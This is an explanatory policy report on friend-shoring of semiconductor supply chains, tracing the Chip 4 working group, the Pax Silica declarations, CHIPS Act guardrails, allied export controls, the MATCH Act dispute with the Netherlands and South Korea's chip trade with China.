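# Friend-shoring of semiconductor supply chains and the Chip 4 alliance

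## What friend-shoring means and what became of Chip 4

Friend-shoring means moving the production of important goods to countries a government trusts, so that it depends less on a rival. Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, brought the term into American policy language in April 2022. For semiconductors, the chips inside phones, cars and AI data centres, the idea took the form of a group of four governments, those of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Its formal name is the US-East Asia Semiconductor Supply Chain Resilience Working Group, but most people call it Chip 4 or Fab 4. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The group's officials held talks in 2022 and 2023. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a much wider coalition that covers minerals, energy and AI as well as chips.

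### The route of one AI processor

The choice of these four governments makes more sense once one follows a single AI processor from drawing to finished unit.

American companies do most of the chip design. Nvidia, the best known of them, owns no fab. Its engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialised software, most of which also comes from American firms. They then send the design files to a foundry, a company that makes chips other companies have designed.

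The foundry builds the chip up in layers. It coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects part of the circuit pattern onto it, etches the pattern into the surface, adds new material and starts again. American and Japanese companies sell much of the machinery for coating, etching and inspection, and Japanese companies are especially strong in wafers and chemicals. But leading-edge chips, which are made with the most advanced manufacturing processes, need machines that project the pattern with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* therefore treats ASML as the bottleneck in lithography, the industry's name for the projection step.

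Fabrication happens mostly in Taiwan, where Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, has its main fabs. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory beside it, or it would spend much of its time waiting for data. This memory consists of stacked chips with a very wide connection to the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American company Micron is the other large supplier. The last step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and the memory stacks into one working unit. TSMC also does much of this, largely in Taiwan.

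So each of the four members has at least one step of the chain that the others would struggle to replace. In *Taiwan says it discussed semiconductor supply chain resilience with ‘Chip 4’ countries*, published in September 2022, Reuters pointed to the same firms to explain why the group mattered: TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and the Japanese suppliers of materials and equipment. But the group had two gaps. It did not include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and it had no member whose main contribution was raw materials. The chain begins with mines and refineries, where China has far more weight than it has in leading-edge fabrication. Pax Silica later tried to address both gaps.

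### Yellen's argument

Yellen set out the case for friend-shoring on 13 April 2022 at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, seven weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Most of the speech was about the war. More than thirty countries, with well over half of the world's economy, had joined sanctions on Russia, and Yellen concluded that the United States gets more done with partners than alone. She then made six proposals for the world economy, and friend-shoring was part of the first, on trade.

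Yellen argued that a country with a strong market position in a raw material, technology or product can use it to disrupt the American economy or extract political concessions. But she also said the United States would lose a lot of efficiency by giving up on trade. She therefore proposed keeping the American economy integrated with those of chosen partners. The goal should be "free but secure trade", achieved through "the friend-shoring of supply chains to a large number of trusted countries".

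In the discussion afterwards, Rana Foroohar of the *Financial Times* asked whether the world was splitting into an American camp and a Chinese one. Yellen said she hoped not, and in the same answer contrasted friend-shoring with a "purely domestic approach" to fragile supply chains. On this view, a group of reliable partners keeps most of the gains from specialisation that a country loses by making everything itself. Reshoring, by contrast, brings production back to the home country. For the United States, a new fab in Arizona is reshoring, whoever owns it, and a new fab in Japan that serves American customers is friend-shoring. The two policies compete for the same factories, but a country can pursue both. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 pays companies to build in the United States, while American diplomats court partners abroad.

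The speech is less clear about who counts as a friend. Yellen gave two tests, and many countries would pass one and fail the other. The first is whether the United States can count on a country for steady deliveries and is free of geopolitical tensions with it. The second is whether the country shows a "strong adherence to a set of norms and values" in running the world economy. Yellen also wanted any such partnership to stay open to new members, and hoped to keep the benefits of deep economic integration with China and avoid a world of two blocs.

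Semiconductors do not come up in the speech or the discussion, and Chip 4 only partly fits Yellen's doctrine. She asked for a large number of suppliers, but Chip 4 groups four governments whose companies already dominate the industry, so it adds no new ones. On its own, it also does nothing about the heaviest concentration in the chain, the fabs in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. It could help the existing producers coordinate in a crisis.

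### Chip 4 from proposal to talks

The United States proposed Chip 4 in late 2021 or March 2022, depending on the account, but in either case before Yellen's speech. The immediate worry was the chip shortage of the pandemic years, which had forced carmakers to halt production. Carmakers mostly use older and cheaper chips than AI companies do, so the officials' stated reason for meeting was quite different from today's main focus, leading-edge processors.

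The four sides first met on 28 September 2022. The American Institute in Taiwan hosted the meeting, acting as the US embassy in all but name because Washington has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, told reporters that it was a "first preliminary meeting" at which the participants "exchanged views", according to Reuters. Wang hoped they could go on to discuss how to work together on future supply problems. Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, had spoken more warmly the month before, promising visiting American lawmakers that partners could rely on Taiwan for "democracy chips".

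Nearly five months later, on 16 February 2023, senior officials of the working group held their first meeting, by video. Taiwan's foreign ministry announced the meeting more than a week afterwards, as Blanchard reported for Reuters in *Taiwan says ‘Fab 4’ chip group held first senior officials meeting*. The ministry said the officials mainly discussed keeping the supply chain resilient and possible directions for future cooperation, but it did not say who took part.

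The ministry's statement, as Blanchard reported it, includes nothing about export controls (rules that require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad) or a joint system to give early warning of shortages. This is thin evidence about what officials said on the call, and it cannot show that anyone had ruled export controls off the agenda. It does show that the participants were not ready to announce a joint project, any spending or a rule that any of the four would have to follow.

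Published accounts disagree on whether Chip 4 was "formed" and whether South Korea, the most visibly hesitant of the four, ever "joined" it. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as forming or joining such a group. A working group with a formal name existed. All four governments took part in the preliminary meeting, and Taiwan's foreign ministry also counted four participants at the senior officials' meeting. If taking part counts as joining, South Korea joined. But neither Reuters report describes a treaty, a charter or an act of accession, or suggests that attendance created a legal duty. Newspapers called the group an "alliance" almost from the start, but "consultation" would be a more accurate word, because "alliance" suggests mutual obligations that no public account of the two meetings describes.

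### Pax Silica

The next US attempt, on a different scale, was Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs in the second Trump administration, convened its first summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound that industry refines into silicon.

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025), lists seven signatories of the founding Pax Silica Declaration: Japan, the United States, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, the Elcano Royal Institute counts the same nine as members, and the Taipei Times wrote of eight. The Japanese list is the most reliable because Japan's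 own official was among those who signed, Ng (2025), in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, gives the same seven names, and the Dutch government did not sign until the following June. The longer lists seem to include governments that attended without signing.

Three of the Chip 4 governments were therefore in from the first day. Taiwan attended as a guest.

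#### What the declaration commits its signatories to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is two pages long in the copy that Lithuania's government publishes. Its signatories use verbs such as "affirm", "recognize", "believe" and "encourage". They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and find reliable partners who keep to fair market practices, which is close to Yellen's 2022 case for friend-shoring, although the declaration doesn't use that term. They support partnerships at every level of the AI supply chain, from mineral refining and energy through semiconductors to AI models. They also see a need to protect private investment from overcapacity and dumping (selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices), and to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. In the firmest passages, they promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology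 and say they intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices. The declaration contains no targets, deadlines or sums of money, and it creates no body to monitor the signatories.

NE Global printed a sharper version as the complete declaration of December 2025. In it, the dependencies are "coercive", the overcapacity is "state-backed", and the signatories seek to build "only" trusted information networks, free from the control of "entities of concern". It also opens with a tribute to President Trump's economic diplomacy. Neither version mentions China by name. It is uncertain which one the seven governments signed in December. Ng, who drew on the State Department's website days after the summit, described the passage on information networks without the word "only". That fits the milder text, but it is a paraphrase and doesn't settle the question. The difference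 matters more politically than legally, because a government that trades heavily with China can sign a sentence about excessive dependencies much more easily than one about coercive ones.

There is good evidence that the Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding. Ng called it non-binding at the time, and the European Commission told EU member states the same before signing. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* quotes a Commission statement that describes the declaration as "not legally binding" and reserves the EU's freedom to regulate. The Commission added that joining would not change the EU's rules on export controls and foreign investment. So a government can belong to Pax Silica and still decline to match an American export control.

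#### Taiwan endorses without signing

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, has not signed the declaration. At the launch in December 2025, a Taiwanese reporter asked Helberg whether Taiwan could become a full participant. Helberg said Taiwan had contributed to the initiative, and he asked for room "to let sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis", the Taipei Times reports.

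Those conversations produced a compromise in January 2026. Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's minister of economic affairs, led a delegation to Washington for a regular round of economic talks, and the two sides signed a joint statement endorsing the declaration's principles. Helberg called the statement a "major milestone" but gave no date for Taiwan's entry. Taiwan had still not signed the declaration five months later, when Isabel Hou, a deputy minister of digital affairs, represented it at the second summit. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) describes Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant" at that meeting.

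Not signing the declaration makes less practical difference to Taiwan than it might seem. The declaration is not binding, so signing it would give Taiwan no new duties, and Taiwanese officials already attend the summits. Taiwan does lack the standing that comes from being listed alongside other states. Chip 4 avoided this problem because it was a working group with nothing to sign, and in that one respect the older and weaker format served Taiwan better.

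#### The expansion of June 2026

By the time of the second summit, on 25 June 2026, seven more countries had signed: Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. The European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Greece, Kazakhstan and Panama joined during the summit week. The State Department counted ten new signatories and 24 in all, according to Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026). Focus Taiwan reported nine new signatories, based on the opening speech. By August the total had reached 25, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

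The Dutch signature matters most of these for chips, because ASML is based in the Netherlands. In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026), trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma explained the decision in terms of economic security and the country's trading position. The government expected joining to bring financing for AI and jobs in the high-tech sector. The announcement contains no new restriction on what ASML may sell.

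The EU took longer to persuade. According to Agence Europe, France and some other member states wanted the Council, which represents national governments, to have a clear steering role, and some feared that Washington might use the initiative to divide them. The Commission was concerned that American export restrictions could limit Europe's access to advanced chips. It joined on the understanding that an EU-US joint statement of August 2025 guarantees that access, and it planned to ask Washington to confirm that no restriction would interfere. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signature on 25 June and presented it as supporting Europe's own technological sovereignty. That goal is in tension with a policy of relying on others, though perhaps no more than the American pairing of Pax Silica with the CHIPS Act.

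With Kazakhstan, Chile and Panama on the list, the coalition also looks quite different from Chip 4. The four governments of 2022 led particular steps of chipmaking, while several of the newer members bring minerals, energy, capital or a shipping route. This is closer to the "large number of trusted countries" in Yellen's speech, and it gives more weight to her first test, reliable supply, than to her second.

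#### A separate statement on AI

The June summit produced a second text, whose signatories are easy to confuse with those of the first. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is mainly about how governments should treat the AI industry. Its signatories support "pro-growth" regulation, plan joint research on energy, minerals and "trusted semiconductor ecosystems", and want to ease the flow of venture capital across borders. They will also "explore opportunities" to export AI technology jointly. Like the main declaration, it lists aims but has no procedure for enforcing them.

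MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports, from the State Department's list, that nearly three dozen countries signed this statement. ITIF put the number at 35 in August, against 25 for the main declaration. A country can sign the AI statement without signing the main declaration, as Estonia did. *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), from Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the country signed the AI text on 25 June and became an observer in Pax Silica. The ministry calls that text the "Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence", which makes the two documents easy to confuse, and any claim that 35 countries belong to Pax Silica probably rests on the wrong list.

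#### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, a smaller group of ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a retreat in San Francisco. The ten were the seven original signatories of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

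This text is more specific than the first one and sets out two categories of things to protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). "Sensitive technologies" covers goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" covers ports, transport, energy, communications and the digital systems that run them. The signatories commit to working together to protect both and propose five working groups, including one on cooperation along the AI supply chain. The State Department called the result "a working partnership with a common baseline".

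Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) classes the declaration as political cooperation that by itself creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations, and leaves specific measures to later decisions by each government. A shared definition of sensitive technology could become useful if the ten countries later write it into their own export rules, but none has promised to. The coalition's most detailed agreement also leaves out the Netherlands, home to the maker of the scarcest machine, and Taiwan, home to the makers of most leading-edge processors.

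Funding would be a better sign of commitment than wording, but the funding record is patchy. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that went through the public records for *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. A second project, due to begin in Panama, would verify cargo and speed trusted shipments through customs. The department spoke of up to $50 million for it and took applications in August, but the public listing showed estimated total funding of $0. As the outlet notes, this discrepancy doesn't prove the money was missing. By 17 November the outlet had been unable to confirm that anyone had received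 an award or that work had begun.

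## The US case for relying on allies

The United States has pursued non-binding partnerships through more than four years of diplomacy. The case for them starts with the division of labour in the industry. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity*, a 2023 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, credits Japan with 35% of the world's chipmaking equipment and about half of its semiconductor materials. South Korea had 56.9% of the memory market in 2020, and the Chip 4 members together accounted for 82% of the industry's output. A country that wanted the whole chain at home would have to duplicate all of this, as well as ASML, so subsidies for fabs cannot by themselves make the United States self-sufficient.

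Another danger, which Yellen described in 2022, is that a rival will exploit a step of the chain it controls. China has since done this with rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and machinery. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* (2026) describes how Beijing responded to President Trump's tariffs in April 2025 by putting several rare earths under export control, then stopped exporting them to any country in mid-May. The paper also reports that in January 2026 China imposed controls aimed at Japan, and over the next two months its exports of the controlled products to Japan fell 43%, with rare earth shipments down 78%.

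This is good evidence that the danger is real, but it doesn't show that friend-shoring chips would remove it. The United States has no more trusted supplier than Japan, but Japan processes Chinese rare earths and specialty metals for American customers, so American companies that buy them from Japan still depend on China indirectly. The think tank also describes the Chinese measures as part of an escalation on both sides, in which Washington imposed and withdrew its own controls to gain leverage in negotiations.

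Export controls are the part of the case that depends most on allies. If the United States forbids an American company to sell an etching machine to a Chinese fab, and a Japanese competitor offers a similar one, the fab loses little, but the American company loses the sale and income it would have spent on developing its next machine. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a Congressional Research Service study, traces this worry to the 1950s and 1960s, when other countries' industries recovered from the war and began to offer alternatives to American goods. By 1969 Congress required the president to consider whether a product was available elsewhere before controlling it. The export control law of 2018 states that multilateral controls are the most effective kind.

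Finding a suitable group for coordinating export controls is difficult. During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated controls on the Soviet bloc and China through CoCom, a small, secretive committee that they dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is open to almost any state, works by consensus and includes Russia. According to CSIS, agreeing a new or revised control takes three years on average, and Russia can block any proposal. This explains the appeal of small groups of allies that make the same products. In its 2023 report, CSIS listed consistent export controls among the goals of Chip 4, although Taiwan did not mention them in its account of the officials' meeting that February.

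### What the CHIPS Act pays for

CSIS puts the CHIPS Act's semiconductor funding at $52.7 billion. About $39 billion was for factory subsidies, $11 billion for research and $2 billion for defence projects. Most of the rest, $500 million over five years, went to a State Department fund for work with allies and partners.

The Commerce Department awarded about 30% of the factory subsidies to three companies from allied economies. In late 2024 it settled awards of up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's fabs in Arizona, up to $4.745 billion for Samsung's in Texas, and up to $458 million for a plant in Indiana where SK Hynix plans to package high-bandwidth memory, for a total of up to $11.8 billion. This reshoring still relies on allies because the manufacturing know-how belongs to Taiwanese and South Korean firms. It could also reduce the concentration of leading-edge fabs in Taiwan, which Chip 4 left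 unchanged.

The CHIPS Act's fund for allies, the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, received less than 1% of the Act's semiconductor money. It covers secure telecommunications as well as chips. Its chip spending has mostly supported assembly, testing and packaging, through policy reviews and training in countries such as Costa Rica, Vietnam and the Philippines. Spreading this work across more countries is useful because much of it is done in China.

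### The guardrails

Companies that accept a factory subsidy must limit what they build elsewhere. The Commerce Department proposed the details of these limits in March 2023 and issued its final rule that September.

The rule applies to the company that receives the money and the other members of its corporate group, so Samsung cannot avoid it by expanding through a Chinese subsidiary. It lasts for ten years from the date of the award and covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, though China is the only one where the recipients have much to expand.

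For advanced chips, a recipient may not build a new fab in these countries or add cleanroom or other production space that raises an existing fab's capacity by more than 5%. The limit applies to the number of wafers a fab can process, so a company can still replace old machines with better ones in the same building if export controls allow it to obtain them.

The limits are looser for older chips, which for processors and other logic chips means the 28-nanometre generation or earlier. Memory has separate thresholds, which match those in the export controls. An existing fab for older chips may expand capacity by up to 10%. A company may exceed that limit or build a new fab if at least 85% of the output serves the host country's market, but it must notify the Commerce Department first. The reasoning seems to be that older chips made in China for Chinese products harm American supply less than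 a surge in exports would.

The March proposal would have applied the limits to any transaction of $100,000 or more, a small sum in an industry where one machine can cost many millions. The final rule dropped that figure and left the threshold to each company's agreement with the department. The law also restricts joint research and technology licensing with foreign entities that raise security concerns. If a company breaks its agreement, the department can take back the full subsidy.

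These limits impose by contract some of what export controls impose by law. A South Korean company that never took American money would not be bound by them, so the guardrails affect only allied companies that want to build in the United States, and only while the subsidy seems worth the restriction.

### Reshoring with a little friend-shoring attached

In its 2023 report, the think tank CSIS argued that the CHIPS Act was at odds with the administration's trade diplomacy. Washington was then negotiating the 14-country Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, which included a section on supply chains. Some members, including Japan and South Korea, already had advanced chip industries, and others, such as India and Thailand, wanted to develop theirs. But the Act bars companies from using its funding in other countries, and the framework offered no additional access to the American market, so partners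 could expect little in return for helping to diversify the supply chain. CSIS concluded that after an "aggressive approach to reshoring", the administration should put more weight on friend-shoring.

The administration answered that the two policies worked together. When the Commerce Department published the guardrails, it promised to keep coordinating with allies so that the programme would strengthen global supply chains. The administration could also point to the State Department's fund and the foreign companies among the applicants.

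This answer is partly right, but the budget supports the critics' view. Japan, South Korea and the European Union pay for their own fabs and don't need American money, but that doesn't help Vietnam or the Philippines. It is also unclear whether the richer governments are subsidising complementary plants or duplicating each other's.

### How the October 2022 controls reach allied companies

Export controls have affected allies more than the subsidies have. The key controls came on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of high-performance AI chips and equipment for making advanced semiconductors. The rules also required Americans to obtain a licence before helping Chinese fabs make such chips. The government justified the rules by saying that China used these products for weapons, military decision-making and surveillance that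 violates human rights.

The United States took this step alone, but its rules also applied to companies abroad through the foreign direct product rule. A machine built in the Netherlands and shipped to China normally falls under Dutch law. The American rule places it under US law as well if certain American technology, software or equipment went into making it. This covers many products, because almost the whole industry uses American components and design software. The foreign manufacturer must then obtain an American licence for the sale, and if it sells without one, it risks penalties and the loss of its American suppliers.

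That gave allied governments a reason to adopt controls themselves, because a government with its own rules can again decide whether to license its own companies' exports. According to CSIS, the bureau claimed authority over ASML's lithography equipment until the Dutch government had comparable controls in force.

Japan and the Netherlands tightened their export controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. From July, Japan required export licences for 23 types of equipment, for cleaning, coating, etching and inspection as well as lithography. The Dutch rules took effect in September and covered the more advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines. These are the generation before extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch had already kept out of China for several years. Neither government named China in its rules.

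The best evidence that the United States needs allies is that the three countries whose companies dominate chipmaking equipment now restrict much of it at the same time. A Chinese fab that is refused an American machine can no longer simply order the Japanese equivalent. But Chip 4 played no visible part in this. The agreement came from direct talks among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The Netherlands was never in Chip 4, and South Korea and Taiwan were not part of the deal. The deal also followed unilateral American action, so it is a mixed example of cooperation among allies.

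### The MATCH Act and the Dutch objections

Many in Congress think the three sets of rules still differ too much. Their remedy is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. According to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), the act would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allied countries have adopted comparable restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If one has not, the Commerce Department would have to extend the American controls to equipment from that country.

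The bill covers servicing as well as sales. Chipmaking machines need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, so a ban on servicing would gradually affect the machines China already owns, which a ban on new sales barely affects.

The bill has advanced in Congress but is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 36 votes to 8 in April 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative group that campaigns for it. By July it and two other chip bills were due to be added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense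 Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them. It also reports that negotiators had replaced an earlier draft's outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission. As of 4 December the final text of the defence bill had not appeared. Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century, so any measure that stays in it is very likely to become law.

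The Dutch government has been trying to get the MATCH Act taken out. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in late November, in remarks that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported at length. Five months earlier, Sjoerdsma had presented the Dutch signature on the Pax Silica declaration as a matter of economic security. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Dutch MPs wrote directly to American lawmakers to warn that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is supposed to protect. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" while standing beside France's President Macron.

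Money is at stake as well as sovereignty. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. That estimate dates from October, when the article still described a bar on servicing, so the softer version may cost less. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

The two sides disagree mainly about how compulsion affects an alliance. Supporters of the MATCH Act can cite 2022 and 2023, when the Dutch and Japanese rules followed American pressure. But the Dutch government kept control of its own licences then and could present the outcome as its own decision. The MATCH Act would set a deadline in law, with a penalty that officials have little freedom to waive. It might well produce tighter controls within a year, but it would make the Netherlands less willing to agree later, when Washington needs its cooperation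 on something that American law cannot reach.

### What Nvidia's sales to China do to the argument

Washington has meanwhile relaxed its own rules on some AI chips, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful processor though not its newest, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

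Sales were slow to start. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Kessler also pressed staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to Betz's 18 November report, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) noted that the halt came a day after the government issued new export rules. In early December Washington was still allowing H200 sales case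 by case, according to Faisal, so the pause is Nvidia's decision, and the company could reverse it.

This policy weakens the US case to allies. The United States has asked the Netherlands and Japan to give up revenue on the grounds that Chinese access to advanced chips is a security threat, but has since sold China advanced chips and taken a quarter of the proceeds. CSIS argues that controls generally lose credibility once a government trades them for economic concessions. Allies fear being "left holding the bag" if Washington changes course, and begin to doubt what the controls are for.

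The United States can coherently sell China processors but refuse it lithography machines, because a processor wears out or becomes obsolete, while a lithography machine lets its owner make chips for many years. Selling finished chips might even keep Chinese companies dependent on American ones. But the US government's 2022 argument was about what China could do with the chips as well as the machines, which makes the H200 sales hard to explain to the Dutch government.

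Congress may repair some of the damage. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If the American government bore more of the cost itself, it would have a stronger case for asking its allies to help.

### Chip supply as a lever for governing AI

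Some researchers think this control over chips could also help governments regulate AI. Companies train the most capable AI models on very large numbers of specialised processors that only a few firms can make. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects that a government can count, trace and withhold, and their supply chain is highly concentrated, whereas anyone can easily copy an algorithm.

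The governments that control the supply could also set safety conditions, such as requiring a buyer to report very large training runs, protect its models from theft or let outside experts test them before release. A buyer that refused would get no more chips. This only works if the suppliers act together, because otherwise the buyer would go to the one with the fewest conditions. Friend-shoring would help by keeping the essential production steps in countries that might agree on common terms.

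Export controls give Washington limited leverage, even in theory. They work on buyers who have no other source, and using them encourages those buyers to find one. When Washington briefly restricted chip design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies, and according to CSIS the urgency remained after the restriction ended a few weeks later. Buyers can also evade the controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Chinese companies can also rent processors in other countries' data centres. Many of the leading AI developers are American, so conditions on exports would not apply to them unless Washington imposed the same terms at home.

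Allies have so far accepted the Pax Silica declaration and the San Francisco Declaration, but neither makes the supply of chips conditional on the safety of an AI system. The "pro-growth" statement of June 2026, if anything, weighs against such a condition. The Japanese and Dutch equipment controls come closest because they make supply depend on military and security risks, but they apply to machines several steps away from any AI model.

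Practical groundwork is advancing faster in American law and business than in diplomacy. The Chip Security Act, the last of the three bills, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 30 November, Faisal reports, Nvidia said it would require foreign customers that rent out computing power to install software that can track processors for US government audits. Both measures are meant to catch smugglers. A government that wanted to enforce safety conditions would need the same information about where the chips are, but it would also need its allies to agree on the conditions, and they have not begun to negotiate these in any of the agreements they have signed.

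## Why South Korea, Taiwan and Japan hold back

### South Korea's business in China

South Korea's caution stemmed first from its reliance on Chinese customers. In 2020, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *The “Chip 4 Alliance” and Taiwan–South Korea Relations*, 41.1% of the country's chip exports went to China and another 20.8% to Hong Kong. Beijing was bound to regard the chip group Washington proposed as hostile, so joining it would put about three-fifths of South Korea's most important export trade at risk.

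Those shares have since fallen. Mainland China's share was 40.3% in 2022, 27.5% in 2025 and 29.3% in the first four months of 2026, according to South Korean ministry and trade association figures reported in Vietnam.vn's *South Korea's chip exports to China are recovering thanks to AI demand* (2026). Hong Kong took another 15.6% in those four months, bringing the total to about 45%. The Bank of Korea's figures are higher because it counts differently, but they fell by the same amount, from 53.1% in 2022 to 40.3% in 2025, according to Financial News' *AI Reshapes the Semiconductor Export Map* (2026).

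China's share of South Korea's chip exports fell because sales elsewhere grew faster, not because South Korea retreated from China. South Korea sold China $32.3 billion of chips in the first four months of 2026. ITIF's *South Korea should choose friends over foes for semiconductor production* (2025) puts the total for the whole of 2024 at $46.6 billion. The Bank of Korea dates the change in export shares to the arrival of generative AI in late 2022, which raised demand for high-bandwidth memory. Much of that memory goes to Taiwan, where TSMC packages it with Nvidia's processors. Nvidia's orders have probably done more than diplomacy to redirect South Korean chips towards friendly countries.

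The factories in China are harder to move. According to industry estimates collected in the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office's *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026), SK Hynix makes roughly 35–40% of its DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, at Wuxi. The estimates also place 35–37% of its production of NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off, at Dalian, and 30–40% of Samsung's at Xi'an.

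ITIF thinks this exposure is a reason to side with the United States. It argues that China is subsidising competitors that will take the South Korean companies' customers anyway, so Seoul should restrict some advanced technology exports to China and work more closely with its allies. The forecast is plausible, since China's Yangtze Memory Technologies already competes hard in NAND. But Samsung and SK Hynix would lose revenue now in exchange for, at best, a slower loss of sales later.

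### From a standing permission to yearly licences

The October 2022 export controls covered American equipment for making more advanced memory chips, so they affected the South Korean fabs in China. Washington gave both companies a temporary waiver to keep those fabs running. A year later, it replaced the waiver with validated end-user status after working closely with Seoul to avoid disrupting supply, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS says VEU program is loophole* (2025).

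Under this system, a committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments and other agencies vets a named factory. Suppliers can then ship it an agreed list of goods, software and technology without applying for a licence each time. The permission did not expire each year, so a company could rely on it when making plans.

Under the Trump administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revoked the validated end-user status of the Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian operations with effect from 31 December 2025. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimated that this would produce 1,000 more licence applications a year. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) argued that the system put American companies at a disadvantage, because no American-owned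 fab in China had the same privilege. The bureau said it intended to license what the existing fabs needed to operate, but nothing that would expand their capacity or upgrade their technology.

Annual licences have replaced the old status. Reuters' *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported the first ones, for Samsung and SK Hynix, in the last days of 2025, and TSMC's fab in Nanjing also received one. The licences allow certain equipment up to set quantities, according to Nam's (2026) *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, and in November SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 permit.

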